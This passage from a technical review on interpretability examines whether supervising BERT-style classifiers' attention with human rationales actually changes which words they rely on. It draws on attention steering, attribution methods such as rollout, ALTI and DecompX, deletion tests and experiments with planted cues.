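The cue contributes more than twice as much, although its vector isn't longer than the marked word's. But marked words usually predict the label, so the classification loss rewards the model for passing on their content too. The value vector at "hate" is therefore unlikely to be nearly useless unless the cue is a much better predictor.

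Zeng and colleagues' experiments show that value vectors can control a model's behaviour independently of the attention weights. They gave language models a system instruction and a conflicting user instruction, such as to answer in English and to answer in French. The models followed the system instruction less than 18% of the time. The researchers then selected heads in which the user's instruction contributed more to the next word than the system instruction did. In those heads, they multiplied the system instruction's value vectors by 3.5 and the user instruction's by 0.25. The models then followed the system instruction 70% to 92% of the time, compared with 58% to 79% when the researchers edited the attention weights instead, with the same amount of tuning. Because these experiments intervened directly on decoders, they don't show how attention supervision affects value vectors.

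### Other heads

Most attention losses leave the majority of BERT-base's 144 heads free. When Eilertsen and colleagues supervised a single head, the 11 others in its layer could still attend to a cue. A loss on the average over heads is only a little stricter. If 11 heads give all their attention to the marked word and the twelfth gives 0.9 of its attention to the cue, the cue's average weight is

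$$\frac{0.9 + 11 \times 0}{12} = 0.075$$

With only these two tokens, the mean squared error of the average is 0.006. The twelfth head's own error would be 0.81, so a loss on each head separately would penalise this arrangement heavily. The heads are averaged only in the loss, so within the network the twelfth head can write the cue in a direction that the other heads don't use, and the classifier can read only that direction.

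This arrangement is more plausible if a model can do without most of its heads' usual attention. Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) describe several studies in which removing many heads, or giving them equal weights on all tokens, hardly reduced performance. They suggest that this is because the residual connection and normalisation both reduce the effect of attention on the output.

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested the same idea on two sizes each of the pre-trained models BERT, RoBERTa and the more recent DeBERTa. For every head, they averaged the attention weights over many texts and used that fixed average for all inputs. Tokens still exchanged information, but no head could adjust its weights to the input. They kept the rest of each model frozen and trained a small classifier on its vectors. Over six tasks, replacing every head's weights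 lowered the score by 8% on average. Replacing only the half of the heads that depended least on the input made little difference in almost all cases, and sometimes improved the score.

The table gives their results for RoBERTa-base. For the last column, they set all attention weights to zero, so tokens exchanged no information inside the model.

| Task | Learned attention | Constant attention | No attention |
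|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Natural language inference (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Named entities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

On sentiment analysis, constant attention recovered 0.07 of the 0.11 that the model lost without attention. Much of attention's benefit therefore came from fixed patterns, such as attending to neighbouring words, which cannot single out "hate" in one review and "dull" in another. On natural language inference, constant attention recovered only 0.03 of 0.12. Supervising attention may therefore be able to affect the model more on natural language inference, where Stacey and colleagues reported better generalisation, than on sentiment analysis.

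The experiment probably overstates how easily a BERT classifier could do without a particular head. Hassid and colleagues' classifier read the vectors of all tokens in all layers, so evidence did not have to travel to [CLS]. They also trained it after replacing the attention weights, which let it adapt to the change. Models with better original scores lost more when their attention became constant, so stronger models may have less redundancy.

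### Layers after the supervised one

A loss on a middle layer leaves every later layer free to collect the cue. At least three layers, with 36 heads, follow the one that Eilertsen and colleagues supervised. If each of those heads gave the cue just 2% of its attention, the weights would add up to

$$36 \times 0.02 = 0.72$$

If the 36 heads also wrote similar vectors, their combined contribution would come close to that of a supervised head with a weight of 0.95 on the marked word, yet none of them would appear to attend to the cue. Later layers can also add a vector that cancels the supervised head's contribution.

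Supervising the last layer blocks this route, but by then the 11 earlier layers have already updated [CLS] without supervision. Supervising any single layer therefore leaves unsupervised layers before or after it.

### What training is likely to change

These routes would let a model keep using its old evidence. Whether training tends to produce such a model depends on how gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter to lower the loss, changes the model when the two losses are applied together.

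The attention loss gives no gradient to the supervised head's value matrix, its share of $W^O$, the feed-forward network above it or the classifier. It acts first on the head's query and key matrices. In the review "I hate this movie", training has to raise the weight on "hate" from 0.375 to 0.94. Adding about 3.3 to that word's score before the softmax is enough, with everything else unchanged. If the vectors entering the layer already distinguish the words that annotators mark, new query and key matrices can produce the higher score without changing the lower layers.

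Only the classification loss can then train the model to use the head's new output, and its gradient shrinks as the model's predictions improve. With cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct label's score is the label's probability minus one, so it is −0.01 for a model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 and −0.5 for a model that gives it 0.5. If a model already classifies the training texts correctly from a cue, the classification loss therefore does little to change which evidence it uses. Training can reduce the attention loss by changing the queries and keys while leaving the rest of the computation the same.

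This reasoning applies best when attention supervision starts after the classifier has learned its task. Researchers often train with both losses from the start, when predictions are poor and the classification gradient is large. The value vectors, later layers and classifier then learn while the supervised head is learning to select the marked words, and they may come to depend on its output. Stacey and colleagues also found that attention changed in the layer below the supervised one as well, which counts against the simplest version of the argument.

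The argument is therefore a prediction about training, and only experiments can test it. One test would take a classifier that had already learned its task, train only the supervised head's queries and keys, and measure how far the attention loss fell and how many of the classifier's predictions changed. Ferreira and colleagues supervise attention in different layers and measure reliance separately. Their experiments test the argument less directly, but under ordinary training.

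### Attention steering as counter-evidence

The best evidence against these arguments comes from attention steering, in which researchers change a trained model's attention weights while it processes a text. Steering often has a large effect in large language models, though we would expect little effect if evidence easily reached the prediction by other routes.

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, which multiplies the attention weights on all tokens outside a highlighted passage by 0.01 in selected heads, then rescales the weights to sum to one. A head that had put 10% of its attention on the passage now puts 92% there. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SEKA, which instead raises attention to the highlighted tokens by changing their keys. SEKA leaves the value vectors in the same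 layer unchanged, so any effect has to begin with the attention weights.

Both studies used a task that resembles attention supervision. The model reads a short biography and picks the person's occupation from 28 candidates. The researchers highlight the first sentence, which carries the most information about the answer. In a second task, the model reads an old fact and a new one that replaces it, such as a change in the sport an athlete plays. The score is the share of texts in which the model gives the new fact a higher probability after the researchers highlight it.

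| Model | Method | Occupation correct, before and after | New fact preferred, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | PASTA | 72.8%, 95.0% | 42.1%, 98.6% |
| LLaMA-7B | PASTA | 87.4%, 95.3% | 58.5%, 99.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | SEKA | 79.8%, 91.0% | 45.0%, 99.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | SEKA | 91.3%, 93.0% | 45.3%, 98.9% |

The second task is good evidence about reliance because the two facts support different answers, and steering changed which fact the model followed. Attention weights can therefore causally affect what a model relies on. The size of the effect depends on which heads are steered. GPT-J named the right occupation for 95.0% of the biographies when Zhang and colleagues selected heads using training examples from the same tasks, but for 80.8% when they selected heads on other tasks.

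Steering methods also adjust many heads at once. Zhang and colleagues recommend steering 50 to 150, and Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, steer every head in every layer. Their method, SpotLight, raises attention to a highlighted passage when that attention falls below a target of 10%. Highlighting the relevant facts in a question-answering task raised the share of exact answers from 52% to 58% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 54% to 59% in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama often followed instructions less well with one head or all heads steered in a single layer than with no steering, but steering one head position across all layers helped.

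Those failures show that changing a single layer can make the model worse, but not that it increases reliance on the highlighted passage. Zhang and colleagues also found that LLaMA's performance depended greatly on which individual head they steered. By contrast, Eilertsen and colleagues' classification scores hardly changed however strongly they supervised their one head, perhaps because the rest of the model could adapt during training.

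Steering all heads made LLaMA perform worse than no steering in Zhang and colleagues' test of PASTA, but it worked best in Venkateswaran and Contractor's test of SpotLight. How strongly each method changes attention probably explains much of the difference. If a head gives a passage 5% of its attention, PASTA raises this to 84% and SpotLight to 9.5%.

In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical account of this trade-off. They add a constant $B$ to the scores of the instruction's tokens in all heads, which multiplies the weight of each of these tokens by $e^B$ relative to any token outside the instruction. In a simplified model of rule-following, they prove that a larger $B$ makes it harder for other text to override the instruction. Too large a $B$ suppresses facts the model needs. An attention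 loss that pushes nearly all the weight onto the marked words in every head could also suppress such facts.

Steering and supervision differ most in what they leave fixed. PASTA changes the attention weights in a finished model, whose value vectors, later layers and output matrix have learned to work with the attention the model normally produces. Attention supervision changes the attention weights while everything else is being learned, so the model can move its evidence into other heads or value vectors. Hassid and colleagues found only small drops in performance after retraining just a classifier, which suggests that even limited adaptation may recover a lot. Steering therefore shows that attention weights influence what a model relies on, but a model trained with an attention loss may still learn to pass evidence to the prediction by other routes.

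## Whether other attribution methods detect a change in reliance

A classifier trained with an attention loss may rely more on the marked words, or it may only have learned to attend to their positions. Attribution methods that played no part in the training can help distinguish the two cases. If the model relies more on the marked words, these methods should also score those words higher than before. If only the supervised attention has changed, the model has probably satisfied the loss while using the same evidence as before. Pruthi and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that low attention to a token doesn't show that a model isn't using it, so attention alone can't distinguish the two cases.

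Ferreira and colleagues ran this test on a sentiment classifier and presented the results at the COLING conference in January 2025.

### How the methods trace a prediction to its words

Last-layer attention is a local method, because it covers a single layer. Ferreira and colleagues compared it with global methods, which cover all of them. One is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced to follow attention weights from the last layer back to the input tokens. It averages the heads in each layer, gives the residual connection half the weight by adding an identity matrix $I$, and multiplies the layers together:

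$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I$$

Input-times-gradient multiplies each token's input vector by the gradient of the label's score with respect to that vector. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduced ALTI, which splits the output of each attention step into one vector per token. ALTI gives a token a larger share the closer its vector is to the whole output, then multiplies the shares across layers as rollout does.

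*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps a separate vector for every input token and carries these vectors through the whole network, including the feed-forward steps. One version stops at the final [CLS] vector and measures the length of each token's part of it. The other continues through the classifier, which gives each token's contribution to the label's score.

These differences matter when a cue is hidden in a marked word's vector. In the earlier two-token example, the marked word's vector contains part of a spurious cue, and the classifier predicts only from the cue. Suppose the last-layer head attends only to the cue before supervision and only to the marked word afterwards, and the classifier adjusts its readout weights so that the score remains s. The prediction then depends entirely on the cue both before and after supervision. The table shows the share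 of the total that each method assigns to the marked word.

| Method | Before supervision | After supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0% | 100% |
| Attention rollout | 0% | 75% |
| ALTI | 0% | 67% |
| DecompX without the classifier | 0% | 67% |
| DecompX with the classifier | 0% | 0% |
| Input-times-gradient | 0% | 0% |

ALTI and the shorter version of DecompX give the marked word a score of two-thirds because its part of the vector, (1, 0), is twice as long as the cue's part, (0, 0.5s). They measure what the vector contains, whether or not the classifier uses it. Only the two methods that include the classifier show that the marked word has no influence. A rise in one of the other four scores is therefore weaker evidence of greater reliance than a rise in either of these two.

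### Results with an ordinary attention loss

Ferreira and colleagues trained BigBird-RoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa for long texts, on 6,920 film review sentences from SST-2. A heuristic algorithm derived the rationales from the dataset's annotations. The attention loss was applied to the average attention over all heads in the last layer and had the same weight as the classification loss ($\lambda = 1$). The scores are averages over 15 random starts.

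They measured agreement with the rationales by AUC, the probability that a random marked token scores higher than a random unmarked one. Scoring tokens at random would give an AUC of 50%.

| Method | No attention loss | With attention loss |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention (supervised) | 35.6 | 78.6 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Input-times-gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 |
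| DecompX without the classifier | 57.5 | 57.8 |
| DecompX with the classifier | 58.5 | 58.4 |

The supervised attention improved by 43 points, while four of the five other measures changed by 0.3 points or less. Rollout stayed the same even though its calculation includes the supervised layer. Attention agreed better with the rationales only at the top of the model.

AUC can stay the same even if a model switches from relying on one unmarked word to another, so Ferreira and colleagues also compared how each method ranked the tokens of the same text in different models. For methods other than the supervised attention, the rankings from a supervised and an unsupervised model agreed about as well as those from two unsupervised models trained from different random starts. This makes an unnoticed large change in reliance less likely.

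Classification still improved on reviews from other sources, with average F1 over four datasets (Movies, Yelp, IMDB and Amazon) rising from 90.1 to 91.0. On Movies, which has only 399 reviews, F1 rose from 91.0 to 93.1, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 4.4 to 2.4. Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of the average gain to fewer runs generalising badly. F1 on the SST-2 test set hardly changed.

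The gain doesn't seem to require better agreement with the rationales. When the researchers supervised rollout instead of last-layer attention, rollout's AUC rose by less than a point, to 28.7, but average F1 on the other datasets still reached 90.9. Across runs, agreement between DecompX and the rationales didn't predict F1 on Movies either. Better performance on new data is therefore poor evidence that these models relied more on the marked words.

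### Forcing the loss close to its minimum

Rollout's small change also shows that ordinary training had barely reduced its loss. To find how low each loss could go, Ferreira and colleagues trained models on it alone, without labels. The rollout loss fell to 0.032 this way but only to 0.064 in joint training. For last-layer attention, the figures were 0.030 and 0.040. The joint models may thus have had little reason to change the evidence they used, so the researchers also trained models under a constraint:

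$$\min_\theta L_{\text{cls}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta) \le b$$

Here $L_{\text{expl}}$ is the loss on the chosen attribution method, and $b$ is close to the lowest value that training on this loss alone reached. Training therefore seeks the best classifier among models that match the rationales almost as well as possible. The first five rows of the table give the AUC on SST-2.

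| Measure | No attention loss | Constrained last-layer attention | Constrained rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 87.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 28.2 | 89.1 |
| Input-times-gradient | 50.7 | 51.5 | 67.6 |
| DecompX without the classifier | 57.5 | 56.8 | 81.3 |
| DecompX with the classifier | 58.5 | 57.6 | 76.9 |
| F1, SST-2 development set | 92.95 | 93.41 | 90.78 |
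| Average F1, four other datasets | 90.1 | 89.8 | 88.1 |

When last-layer attention was supervised, the DecompX score ended slightly below its starting point even though the supervision loss was nearly minimal, and classification on SST-2 did not suffer. The model matched the rationales closely in the supervised layer, but the attribution methods that include the classifier detected no greater reliance on the marked words. This is strong evidence that supervising attention can fail to constrain a trained transformer's computation.

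Constraining rollout changed every measure, including those the loss did not cover, but the shift was smaller on new data. The researchers labelled 50 Yelp reviews by correcting a language model's suggestions. On these reviews, DecompX without the classifier rose 7.6 points, from 60.3 to 67.9, compared with 24 points on SST-2.

Models that relied more on the marked words also classified worse, probably because the other words contain useful information too. Performance fell more when Ferreira and colleagues constrained input-times-gradient. Average F1 on the other datasets was then 82.0, and only about one run in three reduced both losses. They conclude that relying more on the marked words doesn't explain why the jointly trained models generalise better. But the constrained runs differ from the joint ones in more than reliance, so a moderate increase in reliance could still help.

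### Why a loss on all layers is harder to satisfy superficially

The rollout loss acts directly on the attention weights of every layer, whereas a loss on last-layer attention acts directly on only one layer's. Like the limit that Barbero and colleagues derived, the rollout score adds up every path from a token to [CLS]. No path has a negative weight, so one path can't cancel another. To reduce an unmarked token's score to almost zero, the model has to weaken every path from it. In the two-token example, rollout still assigns 25% to the cue after supervision. The model can remove that share only if the marked word stops attending to the cue in the first layer, and then the word's vector no longer contains the cue.

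Ferreira and colleagues trained models without labels, using either the rollout loss alone or the last-layer loss alone. Neither loss involves the classifier, so it stayed at its random starting values. With the rollout loss, the DecompX score that includes the classifier still rose to 77.1, probably because the final [CLS] vector contained so little from unmarked words that even a random classifier depended mainly on the marked ones. With the last-layer loss, the same score fell to 52.0.

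A model could still get around a loss on rollout. Rollout gives the residual connection half the weight in each layer, so content that [CLS] collects in the first of 12 layers keeps only 0.05% of its weight by the end if [CLS] then attends only to other tokens. But Kobayashi and colleagues found that a position in BERT keeps about 81% of its content in an average layer, which would leave about 10% after the same 11 layers. The model could therefore collect a cue in [CLS] early and carry it to the classifier with almost no effect on the rollout score. It could also use the value vectors, because rollout doesn't account for their length or direction. DecompX accounts for both the residual connection and the value vectors, so the rise in DecompX suggests that the constrained models did not mainly get around the loss in these ways.

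### The rise in ALTI

ALTI's rise from 59.0 to 64.5 is the strongest evidence in these results that ordinary attention supervision changed the computation. Ferreira and colleagues describe the rise as small, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 15 runs in each group and standard deviations between runs of 2.8 and 2.4, the difference is nearly six times its standard error. Constraining last-layer attention raised ALTI further, to 68.3.

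ALTI can rise without any change in what the classifier uses, as in the two-token example. It multiplies the contributions of all layers, including the supervised one, and leaves out the feed-forward networks and the classifier. Training on the last-layer attention loss alone raised it to 78.2, even though those models never learned to predict sentiment. The rise therefore shows that supervision changed how attention combined the tokens' vectors, but it is weak evidence that the prediction relied more on the marked words.

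A change in the last layer can affect ALTI without affecting rollout, even though both methods include that layer. ALTI uses the vectors that attention adds, while rollout uses only the attention weights and assumes a fixed share for the residual connection. This could explain why rollout's result did not change. On the 50 Yelp reviews, ALTI rose only from 66.2 to 67.4, which differences between runs could explain.

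### How accurate the attribution methods are

All of these methods simplify the network. Abnar and Zuidema warn that using attention weights to approximate information flow requires many simplifying assumptions. They found a rank correlation of only 0.13 between rollout and gradient scores in a small BERT model trained on SST-2. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) also treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads, rather than of how the network's vectors change.

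DecompX includes more of the network but still has to approximate the nonlinear function in the feed-forward steps. At each input value, it replaces the function with a straight line through zero that gives the same output. The tokens' parts then add up to the correct score for the actual text, but they may not predict how the score would change if a word were replaced. That change defines reliance, so even an exact division of the score is only indirect evidence of reliance.

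Modarressi and colleagues compared methods by masking the tokens that each one ranked highest and measuring how far accuracy fell. Averaged over different amounts of masking, BERT's accuracy on SST-2 was 40.8% with DecompX, 57.7% with ALTI and 66.7% with input-times-gradient, so DecompX was the best at finding the tokens that mattered. When they kept only the top 10% of tokens according to DecompX, accuracy was 2.6 points lower than on full sentences. DecompX and ALTI also performed best when Ferreira and colleagues checked the methods on their unsupervised model. The stable DecompX scores therefore deserve more weight than the stable input-times-gradient scores, which were close to chance from the start.

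Attribution methods also often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues that found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people often treat as interchangeable. The 2026 paper points out that many methods compute different quantities, so we should not expect them to agree. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) questions whether agreement between methods is a good way to evaluate them.

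This objection has less force against Ferreira and colleagues' test, because they compare each method with itself in two groups of models. Two methods can rank the words differently and still both detect a change. In the constrained rollout models, input-times-gradient rose by 17 points and DecompX with the classifier by 18, so insensitivity alone doesn't explain their stability under attention supervision. The test could still easily miss a shift of one point, because the standard error for DecompX with the classifier was about 0.6 points, assuming the supervised runs varied as much as the unsupervised ones.

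### Why deletion does not settle the matter

Deleting the marked words may not measure reliance well, though it seems more direct, because a classifier's response to a damaged text may have little to do with what it learned. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a mask token gives the model an input that never occurred in its training. Its prediction then depends largely on its random initialization and the designer's settings, and so does any measure of the word's importance.

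Results also depend on how tokens are removed. Hase and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on SST-2 was up to 10 points lower when they replaced random tokens with zero vectors than when they used mask tokens. As a remedy, they trained models on each text and a copy with most of its tokens removed. This raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points.

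Retraining also changed the deletion scores. On SNLI, the best word selections from a random search had a sufficiency of −1.5 points in ordinary models and 15.4 points in the retrained ones. The search procedure was the same, so much of the apparent sufficiency in ordinary models came from how they react to fragments. This is a problem for comparing separately trained models by deletion, as Eilertsen and colleagues did with comprehensiveness, because attention supervision could change how a model handles broken text without changing which words it uses in intact text. Training both models on damaged texts first would make the comparison fairer.

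Deletion scores can also contradict each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Suppose a model gives a review's label a probability of 0.9. Keeping only one set of words leaves the probability at 0.9, and deleting that set lowers it to 0.8 because other words express the same opinion. Keeping only a second set lowers the probability to 0.6, and deleting that set lowers it to 0.4. The first set has better sufficiency (a drop of 0 against 0.3), while the second has better comprehensiveness (a drop of 0.5 against 0.1). Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right criterion depends on what one takes an explanation to mean. Changing a cue outside the rationale is a more informative test of whether a supervised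 model still uses that cue than checking whether the marked words are sufficient.

Ferreira and colleagues compute all their attributions on intact texts and use deletion only to check the attribution methods, so deletion doesn't cause the difference they find between supervised and unsupervised models. If deletion favours the wrong methods, their reason for trusting DecompX is weaker, but the attribution scores don't change. Attribution methods that do alter the text, such as SHAP, which Herrewijnen and colleagues use, can provide a further check.

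### Other models and tasks

Ferreira and colleagues tested one pretrained model on one kind of task. They think other tasks are unlikely to give different results, but two other studies give reason to doubt this. Hassid and colleagues found that natural language inference depends more on attention adapting to the text than sentiment analysis does. When Stacey and colleagues supervised attention on natural language inference, attention also changed in the layer below, whereas only the top layer improved in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment. Ferreira and colleagues' results therefore support the tendency claim for sentiment classifiers trained this way, but extending the claim would require the same test on other tasks.

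*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) addresses a related question in images, using known cues so that it doesn't have to infer reliance from attribution methods. The researchers placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added spurious cues to the training images, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually matched the label. They tested two kinds of network, including a vision transformer, on images in which the cue no longer predicted the label. A model that relied on the clothing would do better on these images than one that relied on the square.

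Two of the losses trained the model's gradient-based attributions to fall on the clothing. They raised the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the cue by at most 1.6 points. Training on copies of the images that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, and the models also relied more on the clothing. This training worked best when the cue was separate from the object, as with the square, and less well when a colour tint covered the whole image.

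Gradient attributions that include the classifier should be harder to satisfy superficially than last-layer attention. But Dembinsky and colleagues found that agreement with human annotations improved much more than resistance to the cue. Removing the cue from some of the training images changed behaviour more reliably, because a model can't use a missing cue to reduce its classification loss on those images.

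## Whether performance gains come from the content of the rationales

If attention supervision improves a classifier because the model learns to use the words humans marked, supervising attention with random words should not help. Herrewijnen and colleagues (EACL 2026) tested this. Random words often helped about as much as human rationales, but rationales had a clearer advantage when the researchers planted a spurious cue in the training data.

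### Rationales against random words

The researchers fine-tuned BERT and DeBERTa on four datasets: long IMDb film reviews, short review snippets from SST, HateXplain, and VAST, which contains newspaper comments for or against a topic. They supervised the last layer's attention from [CLS], averaged over heads, and tried five losses: mean squared error, mean absolute error, Kullback–Leibler divergence and the two looser losses described earlier. The target was either the human rationale or the same number of random words, chosen where possible from words outside the rationale. A further control rewarded the model for spreading its attention evenly. All results are averages over three random starts.

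The table gives macro F1 for BERT trained on IMDb, averaged over the five losses. The other reviews come from two sets of difficult sentences, a set of product reviews, and Yelp.

| Training reviews | IMDb, no supervision | IMDb, random words | IMDb, rationales | Other reviews, no supervision | Other reviews, random words | Other reviews, rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
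| 200 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 1,472 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

With 200 or 500 reviews, random words produced nearly all the improvement. With the full training set, neither target made much difference. The unsupervised model's F1 at 500 reviews had a standard deviation of 0.16, so at least one of its three runs probably went badly. Part of the gain may come from avoiding such runs. Ferreira and colleagues likewise found no sign that greater reliance on the marked words caused their gains on new data.

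On long reviews, however, the human and random targets are fairly similar, because Herrewijnen and colleagues convert rationales with a softmax, which flattens them. In an average IMDb review, 33 of the 489 tokens are marked. The human target gives these tokens 16% of the attention, and the random target gives them 6%. Both targets spread attention mostly evenly, so similar results are less surprising for the three losses that use them.

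SST is a better test because its snippets average 22 tokens, 10 of them marked. By the same calculation, the marked words get 69% of the attention under the human target and about 26% under the random one. With the full training set, BERT's F1 was 0.89 without supervision, 0.90 with random words and 0.91 with rationales. On other reviews, the corresponding scores were 0.76, 0.77 and 0.78. Any advantage of rationales over random words here is about 0.01.

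Rationales had their largest advantage in hate speech detection. When DeBERTa trained on 500 HateXplain posts, its F1 was 0.39 without attention supervision, 0.51 with random words as the target and 0.65 with rationales. But on three other hate speech datasets, either target lowered its average F1 from 0.45 to 0.35, so the model had probably learned something specific to HateXplain. With all 14,102 training posts, random words and rationales did equally well on HateXplain too.

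Some of the other comparisons are hard to interpret. The stance test set has only 21 comments, so one comment changes accuracy by almost five points. For 100 SST snippets, the automatic search for training settings gave unsupervised BERT a learning rate 200 to 600 times lower than those of the supervised models. Its low score may reflect too little training. The published table of BERT's test scores on HateXplain repeats the one for SST.

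The control that spread attention evenly scored about the same as no supervision, but it was too weak to rule out a benefit from spreading attention. Its loss divides the entropy of the attention weights by the number of tokens, so for an average IMDb review of 489 tokens it can't exceed ln(489)/489, or 0.013. Multiplied by the weight used for 500 reviews, it could change the total loss by only 0.003, while the classification loss of a classifier that has learned nothing is about 0.69.

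*BERT, but Better* (Pieke, 2023) used a more extreme control, supervising attention with all the words that annotators had not marked. BERT trained on 1,200 IMDb reviews had an accuracy of 82.8% without supervision, 84.6% with rationales and 86.0% with the unmarked words. Supervision with the unmarked words did move attention away from the rationales. The AUC for agreement between attention and rationales was 0.35, compared with 0.66 without supervision and 0.77 with rationales. On Yelp, rationales did best, at 96.0%, against 95.1% for the unmarked words and 95.0% for plain BERT. Accuracy therefore improved even when attention was pushed towards the wrong words, although rationales may have helped slightly more on new data.

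### The noise hypothesis

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that attention supervision adds noise to training, which makes it harder for the model to memorise the training texts. To test this, they shuffled the labels. No word predicts a shuffled label, so a model can reduce its training loss only by memorising which text has which label.

Without attention supervision, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70, but neither overfit when trained with an attention loss. The loss curves looked much the same whether attention was supervised with rationales or random words, as the hypothesis predicts.

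This shows that an attention loss can slow memorisation, but not that slower memorisation caused the gains with correct labels. With batches of 16 texts and five passes through the data, a model that trains on 100 reviews takes only 35 steps. Its poor test score could come from too little training or from memorisation, and its accuracy on the training texts would help distinguish the two. "Noise" may also be the wrong word for what rationales add, since they follow a pattern that the model can learn. Supervising attention with either rationales or random words adds a second loss that competes with the classification loss.

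Research on answering questions about images supports this broader explanation. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) studied two methods that train a model's answers to be sensitive to the image regions people consider relevant. It used a dataset in which the most common answers differ between training and test, so a model that guesses from the question alone does badly.

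| Regions used in training | First method (HINT), accuracy | Second method (SCR), accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Regions people considered relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Without training on the relevant regions, the model scored 40.1%. A simple penalty that lowered the scores of all answers, including correct ones, raised this to 48.9% without using any regions. All of these methods reduced accuracy on the training set. On a dataset whose common answers stay the same at test, training with the relevant regions lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work by reducing the model's reliance on which answers are common in training.

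*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such tests hide the benefit of relevant regions. The models often receive a list of detected objects that omits the relevant one, so they can't learn to use it. This objection is weaker for text classifiers, which receive the marked words themselves.

The noise hypothesis also fits the difference between these results and those of Stacey and colleagues, who trained on far more data. Their model was less likely to memorise its training data, and shuffled targets made it less accurate. Noise therefore doesn't explain their gains with real rationales, which could come from the content of the marked words.

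### Reversing a planted cue

Ordinary reviews contain many words that indicate sentiment, so a model can change the evidence it uses without changing its accuracy. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore added the punctuation cue described earlier (exclamation marks for positive, question marks for negative) to 25%, 50% or 75% of 500 IMDb reviews.

The models were then tested on three sets of reviews, one with the same cue, one with the cue reversed and one unmodified. A model that follows only the cue scores 1 on the first set and 0 on the second, while a model that ignores the cue should score about the same on all three. The table gives F1 for BERT with mean squared error as the attention loss.

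| Training reviews with the cue | Test reviews | No supervision | Random words | Rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Cue reversed | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 25% | Unmodified | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50% | Cue reversed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 50% | Unmodified | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 75% | Cue reversed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 75% | Unmodified | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

Rationales did better than random words in every row. Neither target directs attention to the cue, because the researchers excluded exclamation and question marks from the random words, so drawing attention away from the punctuation is not enough to explain the difference. But rationales differ from random words both in marking relevant words and in following a pattern that the model can learn. A target that always marked the same kind of irrelevant word, such as names, would separate these two effects.

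Even the best model on reversed cues relied heavily on the cue, scoring 0.27 on those reviews and 0.90 on unmodified ones. Giving every review the same label would score higher on reversed cues, at 0.33. The score also depended on the loss. With cues in 25% of the reviews, penalising the total attention on unmarked words raised the score on reversed cues to 0.23, but the other three losses left it between 0.07 and 0.11.

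When 75% of the training reviews contained the punctuation cue, BERT trained with rationales still followed the cue almost every time it appeared, but it improved on reviews without the cue. Without rationales, BERT's F1 on those reviews was 0.55, close to the 0.57 it reached after training on 100 ordinary reviews, as if it had learned about sentiment only from the 125 training reviews that lacked the cue. With rationales, its F1 was 0.83, higher than the same loss achieved with 100 or 200 ordinary reviews (0.71 and 0.58). The rationales probably helped BERT learn from the wording of reviews whose punctuation already indicated the label.

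DeBERTa relied less on the cue from the start. These are its F1 scores on reversed cues, with mean absolute error as the attention loss:

| Training reviews with the cue | No supervision | Random words | Rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

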